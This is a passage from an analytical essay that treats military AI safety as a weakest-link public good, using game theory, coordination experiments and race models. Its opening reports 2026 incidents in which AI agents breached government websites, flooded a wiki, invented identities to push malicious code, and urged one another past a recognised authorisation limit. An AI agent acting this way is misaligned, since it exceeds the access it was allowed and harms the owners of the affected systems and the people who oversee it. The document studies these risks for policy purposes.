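The delay in reporting the breach was arguably more worrying than the damage. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify the agency until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the event. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might otherwise never have discovered it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at least five Australian government websites were affected. Worldwide, OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations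 receive warnings* (2026).

Outside researchers found that the agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. When staff noticed unusual data transfers, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

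None of these systems was a military deployment, and none caused a catastrophe. OpenAI said the Australian breaches happened while it was evaluating a model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In the Hugging Face and British cases, the testers had switched off or reduced some of the usual safeguards. An armed force might guard its agents more closely, but it might also build them specifically to enter foreign networks.

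The incidents show that an agent can cross a border as a by-product of an ordinary task. The agent was looking for figures on medical spending, some of which were on an Australian server, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen Australia as a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to an extreme outcome into an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any realistic way to recover. It warns that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. The 2026 cases are good evidence for initiating failures and limited spread, but they provide very little evidence on whether barriers would hold against something much worse, so they can't supply values for *p*ᵢ.

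### How much a state fields, and how capable it is

A careful major power can be more dangerous than a careless minor one if it runs many more agents. Suppose the major power runs 1,000 cyber agents, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the minor power runs five, each with a 0.5% chance. Each of the minor power's agents is fifty times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the minor power's total risk is about 2.5%, compared with about 9.5% for the major power.

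OpenAI's experience suggests that the number of agents matters. Its retrospective review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age. Even if misbehaviour was rare in any one run, with that many runs OpenAI could still have to warn a hundred or more organisations.

The risk from a careless state also depends on how capable its AI systems are. An agent that can't break into well-defended networks is unlikely to do global harm, however carelessly its owner runs it. A highly capable research model that OpenAI had not released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Limited capability may not protect against careless states for long, since OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A minor power could then field systems as dangerous as a major power's without having learned how to control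 them.

For global risk, the weakest link is therefore the state with the highest *p*ᵢ, which is not necessarily the state with the lowest safety level.

### Shared models and suppliers

The calculation with 1,000 agents assumes that they fail independently, but copies of one model are unlikely to do so. When 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, most of the activity came from a single model, and the agents shared stolen credentials and methods of attack with one another. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about institutions, whose failures may become correlated if they depend on the same models or infrastructure.

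Correlation between states' failures can raise or lower the global risk. Suppose all ten states buy the same model from one supplier, with a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every copy run out of control. The probability of at least one failure is then 1%, compared with 9.6% if each state had an independent 1% chance of failure. But there is also a 1% chance that all ten fail together, which would practically never happen with independent systems. The shared model is therefore safer if one failure is enough to ruin everyone, but much more dangerous if the world could cope with one failure and not with ten at once.

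A common supplier also changes whose care matters. If it skimps on testing and the chance of a flaw rises to 5%, all ten of its customers face the higher risk, even those with excellent procedures. But a single careful customer that finds the flaw and tells the others protects all ten. Within the group, finding flaws in the model is therefore closer to a best-shot good than to a weakest-link one.

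Contractors can similarly weaken a careful organisation's safety. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test that an outside firm, Irregular, was running on OpenAI's models. Irregular had meant to isolate the test from the internet but misconfigured it. The target's made-up name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website.

### Failures that arise between rival systems

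Two states may each test an agent thoroughly and still be unprepared for how the agents will interact. Suppose one state's agent is secretly mapping the other's network. The other's automated defence classifies this as the start of an attack and strikes back, and the first state's systems respond. Neither state could have properly tested for this, because each keeps its systems secret from the other.

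Such failures occur between two states, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states. Ten states form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each of the 45 pairs added a 0.1% risk, the total risk for the ten similar states would rise from 9.6% to 13.5%, even though no state had become less careful.

Within a pair of states, the more careful one may have considerable influence over the risk. If an escalatory spiral needs both sides to respond automatically, either can stop it by requiring a human decision before any counterattack. The better of the two safeguards then protects both states, as under the best-shot rule. If a single automatic response would do the damage, the risk depends on the worse safeguard.

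Some evidence suggests that contact between agents changes what they do. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because it recognised that this was unauthorised. Another agent then sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents that accept one another's goals can end up doing things nobody intended. These agents came from one developer and were not rivals, so the case is weak evidence of how two hostile systems would behave.

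The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the broadcaster VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

A rival may also try to make a system fail. Varian briefly considers an attacker whose effort offsets the defender's. If the defender's cost of protection, relative to his potential loss, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to his potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. Otherwise the defender has to make as much effort as he can, and the attacks continue. In war, a rival would presumably want the other side's weapon to malfunction harmlessly rather than run out of control, but it may not be able to choose which happens.

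### Different rules for different parts of safety

No single rule covers everything that goes into a safety level, and it helps to separate the parts.

| Part of safety | Closest rule | Whose effort matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Best shot | Whoever finds the best method and shares it |
| Watching for incidents | Summation | Everyone who watches a place that others miss |
| Care in deployment | Weakest link, if one state's risk dwarfs the rest | The state whose systems are most dangerous |

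If one laboratory works out how to shut down an agent that has copied itself to other machines, nobody else needs to rediscover the method. No single observer sees every incident, however, so each additional observer may catch something the others miss. Other states can do least about care in deployment, since only the state deploying a system decides when it is ready.

Blomquist and colleagues divide safety somewhat differently. They also treat research breakthroughs as a best-shot good, such as advances in formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. They class the joint development of assessment standards as an aggregate effort, or summation, and compare it with controls on ozone-destroying aerosols. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which they want in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys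 AI.

Blomquist and colleagues are least convincing on standards. Writing a standard is closer to a best-shot good, since a second one adds little once a good one exists, but following it is not. They worry about regulatory flight, in which developers move to places with lighter rules, and they are right that wide participation helps to prevent this. But the ozone comparison understates the difficulty. A small country that kept using the banned aerosols would have done slight damage, while one that ignored a standard for powerful cyber agents might do enormous damage.

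They are half right about monitoring. Monitoring an operator's own agents does follow the weakest-link rule, because only the operator has full records of what those agents did, and nobody else can search the records if it doesn't. The search is also expensive, so a careless operator would be tempted to skip it. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on searching its records for misaligned behaviour, according to Information Age. Watching the outside world is closer to summation. Researchers with no access to OpenAI's records reconstructed the wiki episode from the site's edit history, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its servers four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

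The best-shot rule for research also depends on states sharing what they find, and the overlap between safety and capabilities gives them a motive not to. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the safety-capability paradox. They list shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response plans as measures with little overlap. The overlap is larger for improvements in reliability, which also make the system perform better. Even a method that is freely shared does not make the least careful state's systems safer until that state adopts it.

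## What similar states choose when the lowest effort counts

Care in deployment is the part of safety that comes closest to following the weakest-link rule, and each government decides for itself how much care to take. The simplest case, which shows the effect of the rule by itself, assumes identical states, a strict weakest-link rule and no military advantage from being less careful than a rival. Real rivals may well get such an advantage, called the racing gain, and it can overturn the results.

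### Why every common level is an equilibrium

Let *n* identical states choose safety levels from 0 to 10. A unit of safety costs the state that supplies it *c*, and each unit of the lowest level is worth *b* to every state. State *i* therefore gets

*b* × min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *c* × *x*ᵢ.

If three states with *b* = 3 and *c* = 2 all choose level 6, each gets 3 × 6 − 2 × 6 = 6. A state that goes up to 7 alone loses 2 and gains nothing, since the lowest level is still 6. A state that goes down to 5 alone saves 2 but loses 3, because the lowest level also falls to 5. The three states are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing only its own level.

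The calculation for 6 gives the same result at any common level between 0 and 10. At 0 a state cannot go lower and would waste money by going higher alone, and at 10 it cannot go higher and would lose by going lower. So every common level, from no care at all to the maximum, is an equilibrium as long as *b* is larger than *c*. If *b* is smaller, a state always gains by cutting back, so only 0 is an equilibrium. Unequal levels are never an equilibrium, because any state above the lowest could save money by coming down to it.

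All three states do better in the equilibria with higher effort. At a common effort level *x*, each state gets (*b* − *c*) × *x*, which is 10 at the highest level and 0 at the lowest. But no state can move the group from the lowest level to the highest by raising its own effort alone.

Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove a more general version in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, without assuming that costs and benefits are linear. If extra safety brings diminishing returns, each state has a preferred level, above which another unit would cost it more than it gained even if every other state matched it. Every common level from zero up to the lowest of these preferred levels is an equilibrium, and no higher level is. Identical states have the same preferred level, so their equilibria range from zero to that level.

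### The same states under an average rule

The result depends heavily on the aggregation rule. If the same three states benefit from the average of their safety levels instead of the lowest, each contributes nothing. A unit of safety still costs 2, but it raises the average by only a third of a unit, so the state that supplies it gets back *b*/3 = 1, whatever the others do.

The table shows one state's payoff from choosing full care (10) or no care (0) when the other two states both choose full care or both choose none.

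| The state's own level | Average rule, others at 10 | Average rule, others at 0 | Weakest link, others at 10 | Weakest link, others at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −20 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the average rule, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by being careless (the bottom row) in both cases, though all three would prefer joint care to joint carelessness. Under the weakest-link rule, a state does best by matching the others. If it expects them to be careful, it gets 10 by being careful and nothing by being careless. It has a reason to be careless only if it doubts that the others will be careful. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate provided the others do.

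Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces the game to a story Rousseau told in 1755. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all do their part, but any of them can catch rabbits alone. A hunter wants to stay at his post if he trusts the rest to stay at theirs, but he may as well leave for a rabbit if he suspects that one of them will leave.

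The number of states also matters differently under the two rules. Under the average rule, a state's private return on a unit of safety is *b*/*n*, which shrinks as more states join and would be 0.1 with thirty states. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that drops below the common level loses the full *b* for each unit it cuts, whether there are three states or thirty. More states still make the game harder, because each state has more reason to doubt that all the others will keep to the common level.

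### Why Hirshleifer expected less underprovision

A planner who wanted the best result for all three states together would raise their common level as long as *b* exceeded *c*. A selfish state choosing a common level for all three would make the same comparison. Under the weakest-link rule, then, identical states have no conflict between their own interest and the common one, and the best level is one of those they can sustain without enforcement. This is the main theoretical reason Hirshleifer expected underprovision to be milder than under summation.

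A prediction also requires assuming that the players will settle on the best equilibrium. A 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer made this assumption for two players who each receive 2 if both contribute, at a cost of 1 each. It argued that contributing seems "sensible", since the players' choices match in every equilibrium and might as well match at the better one. Brooks quotes and disputes this argument in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The textbook's argument is reasonable advice for two people who trust each other's reasoning, but the mathematics doesn't single out the better equilibrium, because both contributing nothing is an equilibrium too.

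Cornes and Hartley consider a family of weaker-link rules, each with only one equilibrium. As the rule approaches a strict weakest link, that equilibrium approaches one of the many common effort levels that the strict rule allows, but not usually the best one. They also point out that experiments have not supported the idea that players pick the best equilibrium.

Brooks objects on different grounds, arguing that the sea wall is not really a weakest-link good because a resident who distrusts his neighbour can wall off all of his own land. On a square island shared by two people, he would need a wall three sides long instead of two, which costs 50% more per metre of height, but his neighbour's low wall would no longer matter. Brooks is right about the island, and the lowest safety level similarly matters less to a state to the extent that it can cheaply isolate its hospitals and power grids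 from foreign networks.

### How dangerous carelessness has to be

When states are similar, the product formula for global risk gives a total close to the sum of their individual risks, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. A strict weakest-link rule instead gives an assurance game. Which game fits better depends largely on how likely a careless state is to cause a catastrophe.

In this example, three states each lose 100 if a global catastrophe occurs, and each can be careless or careful. The table uses the product formula to compare a case in which care cuts a state's risk from 10% to 1% with one in which it cuts the risk from 80% to 10%.

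| Expected saving to one state | Risk falls from 10% to 1% | Risk falls from 80% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes careful while the other two are careless | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| It becomes careful while the other two are careful | 8.8 | 56.7 |
| All three become careful together | 24.1 | 72.1 |

In the low-risk case, a state will be careful whatever the others do if care costs less than 7.3. The states are in an assurance game only if the cost is between 7.3 and 8.8. Between 8.8 and 24.1, a range ten times as wide, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the high-risk case, the assurance game covers every cost from 2.8 to 56.7. A single careless state would probably cause a catastrophe anyway, so a state gains little from being careful unless all the others are too.

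The assurance game therefore fits systems that would very likely escape control unless their owners took great care, but it fits poorly if even a careless state would probably get through the decade without a catastrophe. A strict weakest-link rule could also apply to a single danger that tests every state's defences and gets in through the weakest, as the sea does on Hirshleifer's island. A runaway agent searching for computers on which to copy itself might behave this way.

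### What doubt does to a careful state

Being careful alone is the worst outcome for a state in the weakest-link game. In the earlier table, a state that does this loses 20, while a careless state loses nothing. So a government has to judge how likely the others are to be careful.

Imagine a state choosing between full care and none. It thinks that each of the other *n* − 1 states will be careful with probability *p*, and that their choices are independent. All of them are then careful with probability *p*ⁿ⁻¹, and only in that case does the state's own care bring any benefit. Full care pays if

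*p*ⁿ⁻¹ > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, the right-hand side is two-thirds. A state in a group of three then has to be about 82% sure that each of the other two will be careful, while in a group of nine it has to be about 95% sure of each of the other eight. If it were only 90% sure of each, the chance that all eight are careful would be 43%, which is too low. The table gives the required confidence in each other state for several group sizes and costs.

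| Number of states | *c*/*b* = 2/3 | *c*/*b* = 1/3 | *c*/*b* = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Making precautions less burdensome helps a lot in small groups. When the burden of being careful is a tenth of its benefit to each state, two states need hardly any trust in each other, but fifteen still need a great deal.

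If states can choose intermediate levels of effort, the rule applies one unit at a time. A state should add another unit as long as the probability that all the others will go at least that high exceeds *c*/*b*. Mild doubts about whether everyone will reach 10 may then leave a state at 7 or 8. But the others can work this out, and once they expect it to stop at 7, they have no reason to go higher.

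Assuming independence may make the requirement look stricter than it is. If governments all respond to the same event, such as a joint declaration by the major powers, they will tend to be careful or careless together. In the extreme case, a single probability of being careful applies to the whole group, and with *c*/*b* at two-thirds it has to exceed two-thirds whether there are three states or thirty. A public commitment could therefore help by linking governments' expectations, even if it revealed nothing new about anyone's intentions.

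A further difficulty is that *p* depends on what the other states believe. As Crawford says of the laboratory version, a state will choose the highest level only if it thinks the choice is obvious enough that everyone else will find it obvious and will expect everyone else to find it obvious too. Two governments that both intend to be careful may each end up careless if each suspects the other has doubts.

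### Large groups and pairs in the laboratory

Economists have tested these games on paid volunteers since the 1980s. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three aggregation rules when people contributed one after another, with the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under best shot. When everyone submitted sealed bids at once, the subjects made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

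Under the weakest-link rule, someone who has seen a high contribution does best by matching it. The first contributor can rely on that, so he should start high. When people can't see one another's contributions, each has to guess what the others will give. Likewise, if governments could see one another's safety levels, one careful government could lead others to match it in turn.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment in 1990, and Crawford describes it in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and could not talk to one another. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Players each earned $1.30 per round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose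 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest choice.

Choices in the groups were widely scattered at first, then fell quickly. By the tenth round 72% of the players were choosing the lowest level, and it was the most common choice in every group. In theory, a player deciding between 7 and 1 under this payoff table should choose 7 if he thinks the chance that everyone else will choose 7 is above one half. But with fourteen other players, he would have to be about 95% sure of each of them.

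Confusion probably doesn't explain the collapse. In a second stage, the experimenters made effort free, so players risked nothing by choosing 7. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. The experimenters then restored the original cost, and within five rounds 84% of the players had fallen to 1, even though they had just seen almost everyone choose 7. A temporary subsidy for safety might fail in the same way when it ends.

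In groups of two, by contrast, 90% of players reached the highest level within seven rounds when the same two people stayed together. When the experimenters gave each player a new partner every round, effort varied without a clear trend. So a small group was not enough by itself to produce high effort. In a lasting pair, a player could choose 7 at a loss for a round or two to show his partner what he wanted.

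Crawford explains the contrast with an argument about stability. In his version, players choose only between high and low effort. If they meet in random pairs, high effort remains the better choice until more than half of the population has switched to low. If they all play together, a single player who switches makes low effort the better choice for everyone else. A large group is also more likely to include someone who chooses low effort. If each of fourteen people has a 5% chance of choosing it, the chance that at least one does is about 51%.

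The same researchers tried a version in which the median choice in a group of nine determined the payoffs. One low player could no longer drag the group down, and the groups settled close to where they had started. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two payoff tables also differed in other ways. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, note that the penalties for missing the target rose steeply in the median game and could lead to outright losses, which may have influenced people's first choices.

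### Ways out of a low level

Devetag and Ortmann's paper surveys what researchers had found since those early experiments. Several other teams had reproduced the collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but the survey also lists many changes that prevent it or make it less likely.

Communication is one of the most reliable ways to help groups coordinate on high effort. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann used the original payoff tables but let players send free, non-binding messages announcing which level they intended to choose. The messages helped groups start high and reach the best equilibrium quickly. Such messages are unusually believable in a weakest-link game because a player who secretly plans to choose the lowest level gains nothing by persuading others to choose a high one. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that messages should lose their force when the speaker would profit from the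 other side's cooperation even without cooperating himself, and two experiments in the survey support him. His argument applies to a military rival that would profit from other states' caution.

Better rewards also help. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper kept the payoff at the lowest level fixed and raised the payoff at the highest, which lowered *c*/*b* in the confidence calculation. Groups reached good outcomes more often as the gap between the two payoffs widened. Longer games with smaller stakes in each round also moved groups to higher levels, because trying a high level for a few rounds cost less. Not all of these groups reached the top level.

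Groups that start large consistently fail to coordinate efficiently, but Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, found that an experimenter can grow a large group that succeeds. He began with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and added newcomers. According to Devetag and Ortmann, this approach works if the group grows slowly and the newcomers know its history. For the same reason, an arrangement on military AI might begin with two or three of the states that field it, and admit others once there is a record to show them. The drawback is that the states outside the arrangement would be fielding systems in the meantime.

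Another approach is to let people choose their partners. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, found that this led to fully efficient coordination and raised total earnings by about 50%. An earlier version of the paper attributed this to exclusion, because high performers refused in the first rounds to play with low performers, who then learned to do better. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* found a similar result when groups could merge and members could leave.

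These results do not support excluding careless states, because exclusion might punish such a state but would not protect the others. In the laboratory, a player whom the others shut out could no longer lower their payoffs, but a state shut out of trade or an alliance can still field a cyber agent that reaches the networks of the governments that excluded it.

### When nobody knows how much care is enough

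Players in the early experiments knew exactly what each level of effort would earn, but governments don't know how much testing would keep a powerful system under control. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) examined this kind of uncertainty with 580 university students in Vienna.

The students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool. The first ten tokens cost a player 10 cents each and the other ten cost 50 cents each, while every token returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. The weakest-link rule required every player to reach the threshold, while the summation rule required the group's total to reach ten times the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be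 any value from 10 to 20.

Everyone played twice, in different groups and without learning the first result. Before the second round, the players told one another how much they would contribute and proposed a total for the group. The table gives the average probability that a group reached its threshold.

| Threshold per person | Weakest link, no pledges | Weakest link, with pledges | Summation, no pledges | Summation, with pledges |
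|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (15) | 30% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Uncertain (10 to 20) | 2% | 15% | 37% | 50% |

When the threshold was known and groups could make pledges, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups, much as Hirshleifer would have expected. Uncertainty about the threshold reversed the order: even a narrow range of 14 to 16 cut the weakest-link groups' success rate to 46%, compared with 74% for summation groups facing the equivalent range.

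Standard theory predicted the opposite. With the wide range, the only symmetric equilibrium under summation is for everyone to contribute nothing, since one person's tokens barely change the odds. Under the weakest-link rule, every contribution level from 10 to 20 is still an equilibrium. Weakest-link groups with an uncertain threshold failed even though their average contributions were about as high as before, because a few players gave too little. About 5% of players contributed nothing, and at that rate roughly 40% of randomly chosen groups of ten would contain at least one such player. In fact, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because someone had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold.

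Players seem to have used the threshold to coordinate when they knew what it was. When it was 15, 99% of the weakest-link players contributed at least 15 after exchanging pledges. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, each player had to guess how much risk the others would accept, and 17% contributed less than 15. If the same holds for governments, a stated common minimum could be useful even if nobody can prove it is the right one.

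### From students to governments

World politics differs from the laboratory in some encouraging ways. Only a few governments field the most dangerous systems, and they deal with each other for decades, so they resemble the lasting pairs more than the groups of fifteen strangers. They can also talk to one another. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from such differences that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. But they admit that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results apply outside the laboratory.

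That optimism also depends partly on people being able to observe one another, which is hard to do with military AI. The players in Texas learned the lowest effort after every round. A government sees little of how its rivals test their weapons, and it could learn little from ten years without a catastrophe, since even careless states might be lucky for that long. The lack of feedback could help by hiding the disappointments that led the large groups to reduce their effort, or hurt by hiding the successes that built trust in the pairs. The closest match is probably the first round in Vienna, which had no feedback and no pledges. Only 2% of the weakest-link attempts in that round succeeded when the threshold was uncertain.

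Pledges may be less reliable between governments than they were among the students in Vienna, because governments have much more experience of how others behave after making them. The students largely kept their pledges, and their average contributions did not differ significantly from what they had promised. In an earlier summation experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, players promised almost the same amounts under uncertainty but contributed only about half as much. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that this difference may be due to five practice rounds, which showed the players in the earlier experiment how others behaved after making a pledge.

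In the laboratory, every player also gets the same payoff table. A government has to estimate *b* for itself, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. A government that considers the danger remote may conclude that *b* is smaller than *c*. It would then choose to be careless even if every other state were careful, so evidence about the risk might change its choice, but reassurance about other states' intentions would not.

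The few students who contributed nothing are harder to interpret. Some may have misunderstood or not cared much about a few euros, and a defence ministry would presumably think harder. But unlike a student, who contributes exactly what he chooses, a government can sincerely choose 10 and deliver 6, because laboratories, contractors and field units have to carry out its decision.

The largest difference between the experiments and AI safety is in what happens after a mistake. A player in Texas who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 60 cents less than by playing safe, and could adjust in the next round. Most methods for raising a group's effort from a low level also assume a next round, but there might not be one after a global catastrophe. Smaller incidents could partly make up for this, because governments could learn from them that carelessness is dangerous while there is still time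 to respond. But this works only if the state that had the incident reports it, and OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach is not a good precedent.

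## What military competition does to the incentive to be careful

A state that spends two extra years testing a cyber agent goes without that agent for two years. If a rival fields its own agent at once, the careful state may be at a military disadvantage for as long as the difference lasts. The payoffs in the simple weakest-link game leave this out. The racing gain, *r*, is the military advantage a state gets for each unit by which it is less careful than its rivals. State *i*'s payoff becomes

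*b* × min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *c* × *x*ᵢ + *r* × (average of the other states' levels − *x*ᵢ).

The last term is negative for a state that is more careful than the others, so that state loses military advantage in addition to bearing the costs of testing. These advantages and disadvantages cancel out across the whole group. If every state has the same safety level, none is ahead, and joint care is worth exactly as much as it would be without rivalry. Rivalry changes how much a state can gain by being less careful than the others.

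### How an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that all the states are at the same level and one of them drops by a unit. It saves *c* and gains *r*, but it also pulls down the lowest level and so loses *b*. Common care is therefore stable only if

*b* ≥ *c* + *r*.

If *b* lies between *c* and *c* + *r*, every state still prefers that all states be careful rather than all be careless, because *b* exceeds *c*. But each state now gains by being less careful, whatever the others do, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

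With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, as in the earlier example, the change comes at *r* = 1. The table gives one state's payoff when the other two both choose full care (10) or both choose none (0).

| The state's own level | *r* = 0.5, others at 10 | *r* = 0.5, others at 0 | *r* = 2, others at 10 | *r* = 2, others at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −25 | 10 | −40 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

With a racing gain of 0.5, a state still does best by matching the others, but it needs more confidence in them. A careful state gives up the racing gain *r* on top of *c*, so full care is its best choice only if the probability that all the others are careful exceeds (*c* + *r*)/*b*, which is 0.83 instead of 0.67. If the others' choices are independent, a state in a group of three has to be about 91% sure of each of the other two, up from 82%, and a state in a group of nine has to be 98% sure of each of the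 other eight. At *r* = 0.9, a state in a group of three would need 98% confidence in each, so care could easily break down in practice before *r* reaches 1.

With a racing gain of 2, being certain that the others will be careful no longer gives a state reason to be careful, because it gets 20 by being careless and 10 by being careful. All three states end up with 0, although each would have received 10 if all had been careful.

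*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. The condition *b* ≥ *c* + *r* suggests that the same states making the same decision can be in either game, depending on how much advantage skipping a test brings.

The racing gain also matters where the strict weakest-link rule does not hold. In the earlier low-risk example, a catastrophe would cost each of three states 100, and care cuts a state's own risk from 10% to 1%. Care costs 5, and each state would pay that whatever the others did. If carelessness also brought an advantage worth 4, care would effectively cost 9, slightly more than the 8.8 it saves a state even when the others are careful. All three would then be careless, even though joint care would save each of them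 24.1 at a cost of 5.

Rivalry helps in one way, by letting careful states punish a careless one by cutting their own care. Without a racing gain, the careless state would have nothing more to lose. With *r* = 2, it gets 20 only while the others stay at 10, and its payoff falls to 0 if they follow it down. If they would do so after one period and never return to being careful, the state has to choose between getting 20 once and getting 10 in every period. It stays careful if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. If the others take two periods to notice, it has to value each period at least 71% as much as the one before.

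In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, the threat of racing later can similarly hold both firms back now. But restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The drawback for military AI is that if a state ever has to carry out the threat, everyone fields untested systems.

### Danzig on superiority and security

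An early statement of the military problem is *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepted that the United States had strong reasons to seek technological superiority, chiefly that it deters attack. But deterrence works by influencing people who are deciding whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents. He expected complex, opaque and novel technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage, and concluded that the American security establishment would sometimes lose control of what it had created.

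Danzig also made an argument that comes close to the weakest-link account. Other states usually acquire a new military technology soon after the first state does, and he thought their safety standards would probably be less ambitious and less well funded than American ones. A state that pushes ahead may therefore lead for a few years before less careful states have the same technology. He warned that AI systems, viruses or pathogens that others released by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs".

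The leader's later losses may exceed its early gain from racing if a rival copies its system within, say, three years and tests it less. A government that looks only at the next budget or crisis will overlook those losses. Danzig didn't quantify these gains or losses, and he argued that nobody could estimate the risks reliably. He also thought that keeping a human in the loop gave little protection, and less as time went on. His most demanding recommendation was that the United States should help its opponents control their own systems.

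### Formal models of a race

Models of how competition affects safety differ on whose safety determines the outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which slows it down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s*, whatever the other teams' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

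If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the calculation is short. Let μ be the width of the range from which capabilities come, on a scale where dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The same cut adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

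*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so disaster follows half the time. With five teams the risk is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to one half, they choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety just enough to stay ahead.

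*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) drops the assumption that only the winner can do harm. In its model, two states compete for a decisive advantage, and either can cause a disaster that hurts both. Each state gradually learns about the technology. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version raises both the chance of winning and the risk of disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, which gives states a reason to wait.

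Being behind can make a state either more or less cautious. If it is very far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it holds back until it has caught up, so the gap makes the race safer. But if enmity is high and even its inferior AI has a decent chance of winning, it deploys before it knows how to do so safely. Catching up would then make it more cautious, because it could reach the same performance at less risk. The leader may also rush, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

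Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. The game was highly simplified and its players were not governments, but the result makes it less likely that the laggard's gamble is only theoretical.

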